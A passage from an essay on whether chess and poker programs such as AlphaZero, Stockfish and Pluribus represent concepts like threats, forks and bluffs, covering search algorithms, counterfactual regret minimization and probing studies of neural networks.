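Gareth Evans set a more demanding standard in 1982, the generality constraint. As *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) quotes it, someone who can think that a is F must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", for other properties G. Philosophers usually add that the person must also be able to think that b is F and that c is F. If an agent can represent a knight threatening a queen, and can also represent bishops and rooks, it should be able to represent a bishop threatening a rook. Excluding kings, there are five kinds of piece and so 25 combinations of attacker and target.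 An agent with the concept of a threat should be able to represent all of them, including any absent from its training. A network with a separate detector for each combination in its training might defend well without having the concept in Evans's sense.

There may be many degrees between these cases. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that having a concept is a matter of degree, and proposes to measure how much more information a mind would need to select the concept, relative to the concept's total information. A network that already computed which squares White attacks and where Black's king can go would need little more information to pick out a mate threat, while one that registered only the positions of the pieces would need much more.

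### Four tests

Together, these accounts suggest four tests for whether an agent has a concept:

- **It is decodable.** A probe can predict the concept from the agent's activations on new examples.
- **It is used.** Changing the representation changes the agent's choice in the expected way.
- **It carries over.** The same representation works in unfamiliar cases, such as combinations of pieces that were absent from training.
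- **It is available for other tasks.** The agent can draw on it for purposes beyond the one it learned it for, such as reasoning or report.

Even a perfect probe would not settle whether a system represents the information the probe decodes. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is the assumption, often made in neuroscience, that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Dennett's essay collection *Brainstorms* (1978) suggests one reason: a signal's content for the system that receives it can differ from the content an observer assigns. An observer may say that cells in the eye signal red light at a certain location, but the next stage of processing has no use for information about light and at most receives the signal that something is "intensely F" there. Similarly,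 activations that a researcher reads as "White threatens mate" may affect later layers only as "something is F near f7".

The test of use addresses part of this worry, but its result depends on which interventions a researcher allows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that with sufficiently complex interventions and translations between activations and concepts, a researcher can in principle control a network as if it were running any suitable algorithm. The same network might then pass the test for "threat" and for a concept that nobody believes it has. The paper accepts that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but denies that every such claim explains much. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence if the intervention is simple and the researcher has said in advance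 which moves should change. Harding similarly admits only probes that read the activations in a way the rest of the network plausibly could.

Carry-over to new cases can be too strict or too lenient a test of having a concept. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of Evans's constraint and defends a weaker one, and it would be harsh to deny people the concept of a threat because they overlook threats on an unusual board. But success in new cases does not reveal what produced it. Yetman describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model on move lists from the board game Othello with a quarter of the game tree missing. On games from the full tree, 99.98% of its moves were legal. A list of memorised positions could not have done this, because it would not cover new positions. Many narrow rules might have, however, and Yetman grants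 that such tests do not prove that a system works through representations. Similarly, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) points out that even the sceptics in a long-running dispute over neural networks accepted that networks could behave systematically. They wanted an explanation of why a mind that can have one thought can also have closely related ones.

If having a concept requires that it be available for other tasks, many human representations may not qualify. Yetman notes that representations need not be conscious or open to introspection, and that the standard examples in cognitive science, such as the brain's maps of space, work below the level of awareness. AlphaZero's network outputs only a policy and a value, so it could not report a threat however well it represented one. A fairer test for such a network would be whether both outputs depend on the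 same representation, or whether a new output trained for a different task could use it. Reports can also overstate what a system represents, because a language model may define a fork correctly and then miss one on the board.

Dennett's position challenges all four tests. If ascribing the concept of a threat predicts an engine's moves, he would see no need for a matching item inside. But this leaves out how the engine would play if conditions changed. In each of Cummins's versions of the queen story, the remark that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts its play equally well until something changes. The control-implicit habit disappears if the designer adjusts the standard for acceptable moves to suit openings, and the domain-implicit habit disappears if opponents stop contesting the centre. A program with an explicit instruction to deploy the queen keeps doing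 so in both cases.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made the general point in a comment on jbkjr's essay that even if the intentional stance has predicted a system's behaviour in every situation so far, this does not explain why it should succeed in a situation unlike any of them. In reply, jbkjr suggested requiring the predictions to hold in new situations as well, but conceded that explaining why they would hold requires further assumptions about how the system works inside.

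## How search produces forks and bluffs without representing them

Anyone who can read a conventional chess engine's code can list everything it stores without using a probe. The method behind the strongest poker programs is just as easy to inspect when it runs on a very small game.

### A fork in a two-move tree

A fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once, so the opponent can save only one. Suppose material is level and an engine playing White is comparing a quiet move with a knight move that attacks Black's queen and rook. The engine looks one move ahead for each side. If it counted the pieces right after Black's reply, it would miss White's next capture. Engines therefore usually play out pending captures before they evaluate, a step called quiescence search.

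| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Develops a piece | +0.3 |
| Quiet move | Leaves a pawn undefended | +1.2 |
| Knight move | Saves the queen, loses the rook | +5 |
| Knight move | Saves the rook, loses the queen | +9 |
| Knight move | Saves neither, loses the queen | +9 |

The quiet move's lowest score is +0.3 and the knight move's is +5, so the engine plays the knight move.

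Besides the rules and the values of the pieces, the engine stores the position it is examining, the moves it has yet to try, the remaining depth, the score each side can already count on, and the best move so far. Many engines also keep a table of positions they have searched, with a score and a best move for each, in case another order of moves leads to the same position. None of these items means "fork", or even "the queen and the rook are both under attack". In Cummins's terms, the information that there is a fork is at most inexplicit.

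The result would be the same if White had captured an undefended rook. A chess player would call one move a fork and the other a free rook, but in both cases the search returns only a move and the score +5. The engine may never examine a line in which Black loses the queen. Suppose it has already found a different move worth +6. It then tries the knight move, and the first reply it examines is the one that saves the queen, which scores +5. Alpha-beta pruning now rejects the knight move without examining the other replies, the only ones that lose the queen.

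### A bluff in three-card poker

A bluff is a bet on a weak hand, which pays off if an opponent with a stronger hand folds. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn reduced poker to a game he could solve completely. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 into the pot and receive one card. The first player can check (pass) or bet 1. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. When either player bets, the other must call by adding 1 to the pot or fold and lose the 1 already put in. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

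Kuhn found every equilibrium of this game, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a family of them, all losing 1/18 per hand on average. This table gives the probabilities of betting or calling in one equilibrium.

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
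| First player, opening | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First player, facing a bet after checking | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second player, after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

These twelve numbers are the complete strategies of both players. The bluffs are the 1/6 and the 1/3 in the jack column. Kuhn defines bluffing as betting with the lowest card, without reference to beliefs or intentions.

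Suppose the first player has the jack. The opponent is equally likely to have the queen or the king. Checking loses 1 in both cases, because a queen also checks and wins, while a king bets and the jack folds. If the first player bets, a king calls and the jack loses 2. A queen folds two-thirds of the time, which wins 1, and calls one-third of the time, which loses 2. The average result of betting is

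½ × (−2) + ½ × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2)) = −1

Betting and checking the jack therefore both earn −1. If the second player called with the queen less than a third of the time, betting the jack would be better, and if they called more often, checking it would be better. Calling and folding with the queen also both earn −1, because the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack. One bet in four is therefore made with a jack, and calling earns ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1.

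An equilibrium bluff therefore doesn't depend on misleading anyone. The second player could memorise the table, know that a bet has a one-in-four chance of coming from a jack, and still do no better. If manipulation means distorting beliefs, a bluff against this opponent is not manipulation, although the same bet might well mislead someone who had never seen the table.

The bluffs also depend on the stakes. If the bet is 2 instead of 1, betting the jack loses 3 to a king and wins at most 1 from a queen. Even if the opponent always folds a queen, betting averages −1, no better than checking. Kuhn found that neither player bluffs at these stakes. A program that solved both versions would bluff when the bet is 1 but not when it is 2, although the two versions differ only in their payoffs.

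### Counterfactual regret minimization

Full-sized poker is far too large to solve by hand, so programs approximate an equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) builds up the method from rock-paper-scissors. Someone who plays rock against paper loses 1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won 1, so the player's regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under regret matching, the player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals, which gives 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. If scissors then loses to rock, the totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

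CFR applies this rule separately at every information set, which consists of everything the player to act knows. In Kuhn's game that means the player's own card and the actions so far, which gives 12 information sets, one for each number in the table. The program plays both sides:

1. It sets every regret to zero and gives both actions at each information set a probability of one half.
2. It deals the cards and follows every possible sequence of actions to the end of the hand.
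3. At each information set, it calculates what each action would earn if both players then followed their current probabilities. It also calculates what the current mix of actions earns.
4. It subtracts the second figure from the first to get the regret for each action, multiplies this by the probability that the opponent's play would lead to that point, and adds the result to a running total.
5. It sets new probabilities by regret matching and deals again.

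Suppose the first deal gives the first player the jack and the second player the queen. With every probability at one half, betting the jack earns −0.5 and checking it earns −1.25, for an average of −0.875. The regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking, so the program will bet the next time it has the jack. Calling a bet with the queen would have won 2 and folding would have lost 1, so the program will call the next time it faces a bet with the queen. If the same cards come up again, betting the jack loses 2, while checking would have lost only 1. The total regrets become 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking, and the probability of bluffing with the jack falls to 3/8.

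The probabilities keep swinging like this, but their average over many deals approaches an equilibrium. For each information set, Neller and Lanctot's program stores a text label for the card and the actions so far, plus six numbers: a regret total, a current probability and a running sum of past probabilities for each of the two actions. The bluff is the probability of betting stored under the label for a jack with no actions yet. The program reached that probability by calculating how much more money another action would have made.

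### What the makers of Libratus and Pluribus said

Libratus, built by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Two years later Pluribus, a joint project with Facebook, beat professionals at the six-player game. Both combined forms of CFR with search during play.

When TIME asked Sandholm how he had taught Libratus to bluff, he said that bluffing was "not really programmed in" (Eadicicco, 2017, *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*). The algorithm takes in the rules and produces a strategy that includes bluffs. Brown likewise told The Christian Science Monitor that none of Libratus's algorithms were specific to poker (*Bot makes poker pros fold*).

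Brown was more explicit about deception in BBC News' *Pluribus*, where he said that when Pluribus bluffs, "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", because bluffing is just the way to make the most money. *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes one such hand. Pluribus held an ace and a two and never made a pair, but it kept betting and finally put in all its remaining chips, worth $6,550. Its last opponent, Linus Loeliger, folded a pair of kings that would have won.

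These remarks come from people who know the algorithm, and they fit what CFR does in Kuhn's game. But Brown also used mental terms when they were convenient, telling Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that "the AI knows" its opponents will fold if it bets only with good hands. Pluribus does perform a calculation that corresponds to this. According to Facebook (2019), it tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it might hold. It works out what it would do with each, balances its strategy across them so that its bets reveal little, and only then acts on its actual cards. Pluribus therefore represents what an opponent who knew its strategy could infer about its hand, which is one part of deliberate deception.

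Neither program's method required a record of what a particular opponent believed. Pluribus did not adapt to the players at the table. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, say that Libratus did not look for tells, keep statistics on its opponents or use their cards even when the game revealed them. It did patch its own strategy overnight where opponents had found weaknesses. Deceiving someone ordinarily involves trying to give them a false belief. Pluribus's bluffs are chosen to win money, on the assumption that opponents may know exactly how often it bluffs.

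### Null-move search

Some chess engines do calculate a board threat explicitly. They make a null move, which Plaat defines as a pass that changes only whose turn it is, and search the resulting position. In the beginners' position, an engine playing Black would pass, find that White's queen mates on f7, and get back the score of a lost game. That score is the first term in the formula for the size of a threat, seen from Black's side.

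Engines mainly use this number to save work. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) describes a method that assumes the best legal move is always better than passing. The engine passes, searches less deeply than usual, and checks whether the score still reaches a bound called β. The opponent can already hold the engine to β by choosing a different move earlier, and so would avoid any position worth more. If passing reaches β, a real move should do at least as well, and the engine can stop searching the position.

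The standard program uses the result of passing only when it finds no serious threat. If passing scores badly, the program discards the score and searches the position normally. The search also tests only whether the score reaches β, so it doesn't measure how large the threat is. A threat to win a pawn can change the result in a close position but make no difference when the side to move is a queen ahead.

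Other programmers have used the discarded result. Chess Programming Wiki's *Null Move Pruning* lists discussions of extending the search when passing allows mate, and a 2003 proposal by Sergei Markoff for a "same threat extension". As its name implies, that extension has to match threats across positions, which plain minimax never does.

Identifying a threat is harder than detecting that one exists. Alpha-beta stops at the first reply that refutes the pass, which may not be the move a player would call the threat. In *Threat detection*, an online discussion among engine programmers, Muller considers an exchange in which a rook takes a rook, a knight recaptures and a queen takes the knight. He proposes that an engine should never label a recapture as the threat, so that it identifies the first capture instead and tries moving the attacked rook away. Another programmer suggests searching the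 captures that win the most material first.

Null-move search fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. Whichever side moves must give up its pawn. If it is Black's turn, the engine tries a pass, finds that White would then lose a pawn, and may stop searching the position because it looks good for Black. But Black can't actually pass, and any move loses its own pawn. Engines therefore usually avoid null moves in endgames where a side has only a king and pawns.

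Because the search after a pass is shallow, it can also miss a threat that takes several moves to carry out. To fix both problems, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu keep searching, one move less deep, when a pass reaches β. If no real move reaches β, the program treats the position as zugzwang and searches it again at full depth. On 138 tactical positions, this version solved 71, compared with 65 for the standard version with the same shallow null-move search, but examined about 70% more positions. They had removed test positions in which either side had only a king and pawns, so the gain probably came mostly from threats that the shallow search had missed. But according to the Chess Programming Wiki, Robert Hyatt tested many variants in his engine Crafty and concluded that they did not help at all.

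The null-move score is still the best candidate for a general representation of threats in a conventional engine. It is a single number that reflects threats from any piece, and the engine's search depends on it. But it shows only that passing would lose too much material. After a knight forks the queen and rook, a null-move search finds only that passing would lose 9 points, and it would find the same for an undefended queen under attack. The engine also computes this number only because a programmer decided that passing was worth examining.

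### Whether the tree is the representation

A defender of the engine could accept all of this but argue that the search tree represents the fork. After the knight move, the opponent saves the queen and loses the rook in one branch, and saves the rook and loses the queen in another. On this view, a fork consists of exactly these facts, so a separate label would add nothing.

How much of the search tree a program stores depends on the method. MCTS keeps its tree in memory. Ordinary minimax holds one line of play at a time and mostly discards it after returning the score, so the complete tree may exist only in an observer's diagram. An engine that did store every branch would represent this particular fork, in the sense that it would hold all the facts that make the move a fork.

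The engine still would not represent what this fork shares with others. A pawn that attacks two bishops produces a tree with different positions and moves and a minimum of +3. A person looking at both trees can see that in each, saving one piece loses the other. The engine never compares the two trees, and none of its choices depends on their similarity. After searching ten thousand forks, it takes just as long to search the next one, unless it has stored that exact position, whereas a person who has learned to look for forks finds new ones faster.

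A short routine could detect forks in a stored search tree very accurately, so the concept is decodable from the tree. But the engine chooses its move from the minimum scores alone. Success with unfamiliar forks would not show that the engine had the concept either, because minimax applies the rules afresh each time and can therefore handle every combination of attacker and target.

The poker table supports this defence less. In Kuhn's game, the program calculates what happens when the queen calls or folds, but the finished strategy keeps only the probabilities. The first player's bluff and the second player's bluff are separate entries, and nothing marks them as the same kind of act. Pluribus comes somewhat closer. Hold'em has too many situations to store individually, so Pluribus groups similar ones and treats each group as a single situation. It therefore does represent something that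 the members of a group share. But the members are decision points, whereas a bluff is one of the actions Pluribus may choose at a decision point.

The defender might reply that having a concept just means handling every instance of it correctly. On that view, a program that searches the full tree would have the concept of a fork as soon as it had the rules of chess. It would also have the concept of every other pattern definable over the tree, such as a move that leaves the opponent exactly three replies that lose a bishop. The tree contains the facts about all these patterns in the same way, and nothing in the search singles out the fork.

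## What probes find about threats in chess networks

Unlike a minimax search, a neural network has to evaluate a position without playing out the moves, and it may do so by detecting patterns such as forks and threats. To test whether a network detects threats, researchers need a definition that a computer can apply to thousands of positions, and several have used Stockfish's.

### The "threats" term in Stockfish 8

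Stockfish 8 evaluated a position by adding up a dozen features, including material, mobility, king safety and "threats". Besides undefended pieces and safe pawn advances, the threats feature took account of rooks lined up with a target behind another piece, according to McGrath and colleagues. The engine scored each side separately and subtracted:

threats = White's threats − Black's threats

It kept one set of values for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and blended them according to the material left on the board.

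This number does not measure the size of a board threat, because calculating it involves no comparison between a pass and the best reply. The threats feature adds a bonus for each arrangement of pieces that often leaves the opponent worse off. A queen that attacks an undefended knight earns the bonus even if taking the knight would allow mate. Most dangers to the king count towards the separate king-safety score instead, so the threats feature would largely miss the mate threat in the beginners' position.

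### Stockfish's neural evaluation

Since version 12, Stockfish has had a small neural network for evaluating positions, and for several versions it also kept its hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two in version 14.1 on 100,000 positions. They fitted a weighted sum of the hand-written features to the network's output and found that this sum explained less than half of the variation.

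They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each feature contributed. A feature's Shapley value is the improvement in fit from adding it, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

| Feature | Share in the hand-written evaluation | Share in the neural evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (marks down endgames that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
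| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

When the eight smaller or similar features are included, the shares for the hand-written evaluation add up to 1, as they should. The shares for the neural evaluation add up to about 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the features explain less than half of its output. Whichever total is used, the threats feature explains almost nothing.

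The probe results do not show that the network ignores threats. The hand-written evaluation contains an explicit threats term, but that term accounts for only 1.2% of the variation because differences in material account for most of it. A program can contain a concept that is decisive in some positions but contributes very little on average.

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every feature was easier to predict after that layer than before it, but the scores for threats and king safety stayed low. They then examined by hand positions where the network and Stockfish's hand-written evaluation disagreed about which side was clearly better. The network's evaluation was more accurate for forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, including threats that would take several moves to carry out. The hand-written evaluation often overrated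 the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once. This part of the study has no error rates, but it offers a plausible reason for the low probe scores, which is that the probes were trained to predict Stockfish's old definition of threats while the network had learned a better one.

According to the release notes for version 16.1, Stockfish's developers later removed the hand-written evaluation, which included the threats feature. In version 18, they gave the network a new kind of input, which they call "Threat Inputs". NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) explains that each of these inputs stands for a pair of pieces on particular squares, and is active when the second piece stands on a square that the first one attacks. In version 19, the developers removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

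In the beginners' position, one such input would encode that the queen on h5 attacks the pawn on f7, and another that the bishop on c4 does, but neither would encode that the queen's capture is mate. The developers supply the attacks, and the network still has to learn which of them are threats. Even so, a probe that found threats in a recent Stockfish network would be weak evidence about what a network can learn without that help. AlphaZero is a better test because its input includes where the pieces are but not what they attack.

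### Sparse linear probes on AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They used the features of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 functions of their own. One of these is true if a knight attacks two pieces more valuable than itself and is not pinned, and another is true if the player can capture the opponent's queen. A third, has_mate_threat, is true if the opponent could mate in one move if given the turn, which matches the hypothetical pass in the definition of a board threat.

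The researchers drew positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. For each numerical concept, they trained the probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of yes and no positions, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. They trained a separate probe for each of the 20 blocks in AlphaZero's network and repeated this at many points in the network's training.

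If z is the list of 16,384 activations after a block, the probe's prediction is

g(z) = w · z + b

for a numerical concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the same sum passes through a function that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

where c is the correct label. The first part measures the probe's errors. The second makes every non-zero weight costly, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Such a probe is called sparse. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental features of its training positions.

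McGrath and colleagues scored numerical concepts with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they doubled the accuracy and subtracted one, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, which shows what random computation adds. Probes trained to predict random numbers should fail, and they scored about zero everywhere. (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of the board game Hex, makes a similar correction by subtracting accuracy on a random control, a difference that *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) calls selectivity.)

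These comparisons matter because a network cannot add information about a position and can only make the information already in the input easier to extract. For example, the placement of the pieces already determines whether White threatens mate. McGrath and colleagues interpret a rise in r² between layers as a measure of how much more information a simple linear probe can extract from the later layer.

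### What the AlphaZero probes found

The probes predicted has_mate_threat with high accuracy, which rose throughout the network. They also predicted well whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, improving over the first several blocks. Most of these abilities appeared after about 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar results. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) probed an open-source chess network for nine concepts and reports the same pattern, with the network coming to represent check first and threats to either queen soon afterwards.

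Probes of AlphaZero predicted Stockfish 8's threats feature with a fairly low r² even at their best. The r² peaked in an early block and fell sharply in the later ones. It also fell late in training, as AlphaZero became stronger.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the peak may be low because the feature records both that a piece is under attack and how many points that is worth, and AlphaZero may detect the same attacks but value them differently. The probes for mate and queen captures succeeded, which fits this explanation because those labels involve no judgement of value.

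The sparsity penalty may also make probes miss information that a network has. Suppose a network has one activation for each square, which is 1 if the player can capture a queen there and 0 otherwise. A probe with a weight of 1 on every square would be perfect. But each weight reduces the error only in positions where a queen can be captured on that square. If that happens in a fraction p of positions, the best weight (ignoring the constant b) is 1 − λ/(2p), or zero when p is below λ/2. In a balanced set, half the positions contain a capturable queen, so p averages 0.5/64, or 0.8%. With λ at 0.01, one of the values McGrath and colleagues tried, a square with this average p gets a weight of only 0.36, and squares with p below 0.5% get a weight of zero. The probe would miss queens on unusual squares even though the network had detected them.

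The fall in later blocks also has more than one possible cause. The network may discard information about threats after using it to work out something else, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. McGrath and colleagues favour the view that threats are an intermediate result that later layers need but the outputs do not use directly.

Stockfish 8's total score was easier to predict than its threats feature. From 64,000 training steps onwards, r² for the total score exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of the probe's errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

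Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. A count of the pieces puts White 9 points behind, although the material is about to be level. Stockfish 8's evaluation function can return that score because it doesn't account for the recapture, which the search handles. The probe was trained to reproduce the same score, but it predicted a better one for White, apparently because the activations already reflected the coming capture.

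This evidence is unusual because nobody trained the probe to detect capturable queens. The twelve positions showed up as errors on another task, in the first combination of concept, block and training step that McGrath and colleagues examined. Twelve is a small sample, but positions in which a player can simply take a queen are uncommon enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Does a mate threat require look-ahead?

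McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network models its opponent's possible moves and their consequences. They argue that training the policy output to match the search has built at least one move of look-ahead into the network, so not all look-ahead happens in the search.

The probes show that the later blocks contain, in an accessible form, the answer that a one-move search after a pass would give, but not how the network arrives at it. The network might represent White's capture on f7 and then check whether Black's king can escape. Or it might recognise a static arrangement in which two white pieces attack a square beside the king, only the king defends that square, and the king has nowhere to go. Both methods would give the same answer in the beginners' position, but only the first involves computation about a later move.

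The rise in accuracy from block to block is compatible with both explanations. Each block contains two steps that pass information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to connect a bishop with a target at the far end of a long diagonal. This must explain some of the improvement, but it cannot easily explain all of it, because the mate-threat probes kept improving well after information could have crossed the board. The later blocks process mate threats further, whether by following moves or by recognising more complicated arrangements of pieces.

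McGrath and colleagues also examined the activations without choosing labels beforehand. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the 256 activations for each square as a sum of recurring patterns, with 36 patterns per block. One pattern in the third layer matched the number of opposing pieces that could move to each square. Others traced both players' diagonal moves, starting with short moves and reaching further in later layers. These patterns strengthen the case that the network computes what the opponent could do, but they provide no evidence that it represents the position that would result. Most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

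Pálsson and Björnsson dispute the role of the policy output. Stockfish's network has no policy output and returns only an evaluation, yet it detects forks and mating attacks that the hand-written evaluation would need a search to find. A network can therefore gain this ability without being trained to choose moves. Their result doesn't rule out one-move look-ahead, but it makes the static explanation more plausible, because a network as shallow as Stockfish's has few steps in which to follow a sequence of moves.

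### Concepts that fade in later layers

Probes of AlphaZero found that one concept became easier to detect in later layers and another became harder. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report that concepts generally become harder to detect, and they draw a much broader conclusion from this. They probed an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters, which plays at grandmaster level without search, for six concepts: open files and diagonals, knight outposts, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, and pawn advances on each wing. None of these is a threat, but the finding should also apply to threats if it is general.

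The standard positions came from a published test suite of 1,500. Another 240 came from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and experts chose 40 of these to illustrate each concept. Since a shuffled start makes memorised openings useless, a concept that can still be detected in these positions is more likely to be general.

In early layers, the best probes reached 80–85% accuracy on standard positions. By layer 15, accuracy typically fell to 50–65%, where guessing achieves 50%. Probes trained on standard chess were also less accurate on Chess960. For knight outposts, the accuracy of the best method fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers develop "alien" representations, and that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding.

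Probe accuracy falls on Chess960, but by less than the 10–20% described in the paper. The 18 comparisons in its results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Accuracy for control of the centre, measured by logistic regression, barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.2%. Single results are also uncertain. If a test uses 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. But accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

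The probe, rather than the network, may cause the drop in accuracy. In standard chess, knight outposts tend to occur alongside certain pawn structures and castled kings, and a probe trained only on standard positions can rely on these correlations. Its accuracy would then fall on Chess960 even if the network had a general representation of outposts. Training the probes only on Chess960 avoids this problem but leaves just 32 examples of a concept for training and 8 for testing in each round. Accuracy was often even lower with this method, as expected with so few examples of 1,024-dimensional activations.

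There are also reasons to doubt the claim about depth. The transformer reads a position and a candidate move as a sequence of 79 symbols, and two of the three probing methods use only the activations at the symbol for the move. In the last layers, the network has to use those activations to evaluate the move. Once the presence of a knight on an outpost has affected the evaluation, the activations no longer have to encode it.

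The third method reads the activations at all 79 symbols. It could in principle match logistic regression by ignoring all but one of them, but it scored 12 to 17 points lower on standard positions. A probe that does worse with more information is not making the best use of it, so its low scores do not show that the information is missing. For pawn play in the centre, one probe trained on standard chess scored below 50% on Chess960 at layer 15. If the concept were absent, the probe would score about 50% by guessing, so a lower score suggests noise or a misleading clue.

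The late layers could fairly be called "alien" if they organised positions by concepts that people do not share. Low scores on six human labels cannot establish this, because they are equally consistent with late layers that contain familiar information nobody probed for, such as which move is best and who is winning. The AlphaZero results also count against a universal decline, because mate threats, which bear directly on the next move and the result of the game, remained easy to read in the late layers.

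A transcoder can find recurring patterns in a network without labels chosen in advance. It is a second network that imitates the original's computations using only a few active units at a time. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder for Maia-3, which belongs to a series of networks that predict the moves people play, and examined the positions and squares that activated each unit most. Many units corresponded to forks and pins, and were most active on the squares involved. This is better evidence for a concept of a fork than a successful probe, because the transcoder was trained without labels for forks. But Maia learns from human games, in which people play and avoid forks deliberately. A unit's strongest activations may also fit a concept more closely than its weaker ones.

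### Accuracy and importance

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies a concept. In the beginners' position, suppose Black's knight stands on h6 instead of g8. White's queen and bishop still attack f7, but the knight now defends it, so the capture is no longer mate. A probe that only counted attackers near the king would predict a mate threat in both positions. It could still score well, because such near misses are rare in an ordinary test set. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions held out from the same pool of games, which shows only that whatever a probe detects carries over to unfamiliar positions. Testing probes on pairs of positions like these would be stricter.

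Experiments on small chess variants show that probe scores can mislead in either direction. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained one agent on a 4 by 5 board and another on a 6 by 6 board. The smaller agent learned to play almost perfectly, yet probes found only a weak representation of whether it was in check. It either played without that concept or stored it in a form the probes could not read. In the larger agent, probes could predict mate threats at the start of training. They attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input forward unchanged. Without the comparison with an untrained network, the score later in training would have seemed to result from learning.

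They also use the label has_mate_threat for two different concepts, describing it in one place as checkmate being available and in another as the opponent being able to mate in one move. A player can recognize the first by finding a legal move that gives mate, but recognizing the second requires considering what the opponent would do if it were their turn.

A probe can accurately detect the right concept without showing how much that concept matters to the network's play. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) measured this directly in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, using Stockfish 15.1. For each of six concepts, such as having two bishops when the opponent does not, they removed every position with that concept from the training data. Each network trained this way then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one, and they used the loss in playing strength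 to measure the concept's importance.

Networks trained without positions in which only one side had a queen were 31.6 Elo rating points weaker than the normal network, equivalent to scoring 45.5% against it. The loss was 21.7 points for the bishop pair and 10 for the knight pair. Removing positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen because it was irrelevant, made no significant difference.

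The correlation between the accuracy of linear probes and this loss of strength was 0.69. Pálsson (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* includes the study, calls the two "only moderately correlated". Probes predicted the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, though the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. The correlation rose to 0.83 when Pálsson and Björnsson used the difference in probe accuracy between the normal network and the one that had never seen the concept, and to 0.92 with a small neural network as the probe. These figures are rough because they rest on only six concepts, and a correlation at least as strong as 0.69 would arise by chance about one time in eight. None of the six was a threat, so it is unknown how well probe accuracy tracks the importance of threats.

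In the same study, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen, even though the network could still use them to put the queen back on the board. A fall in probe scores, like those in AlphaZero's late blocks and in Lomasov and colleagues' transformer, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that information has been lost.

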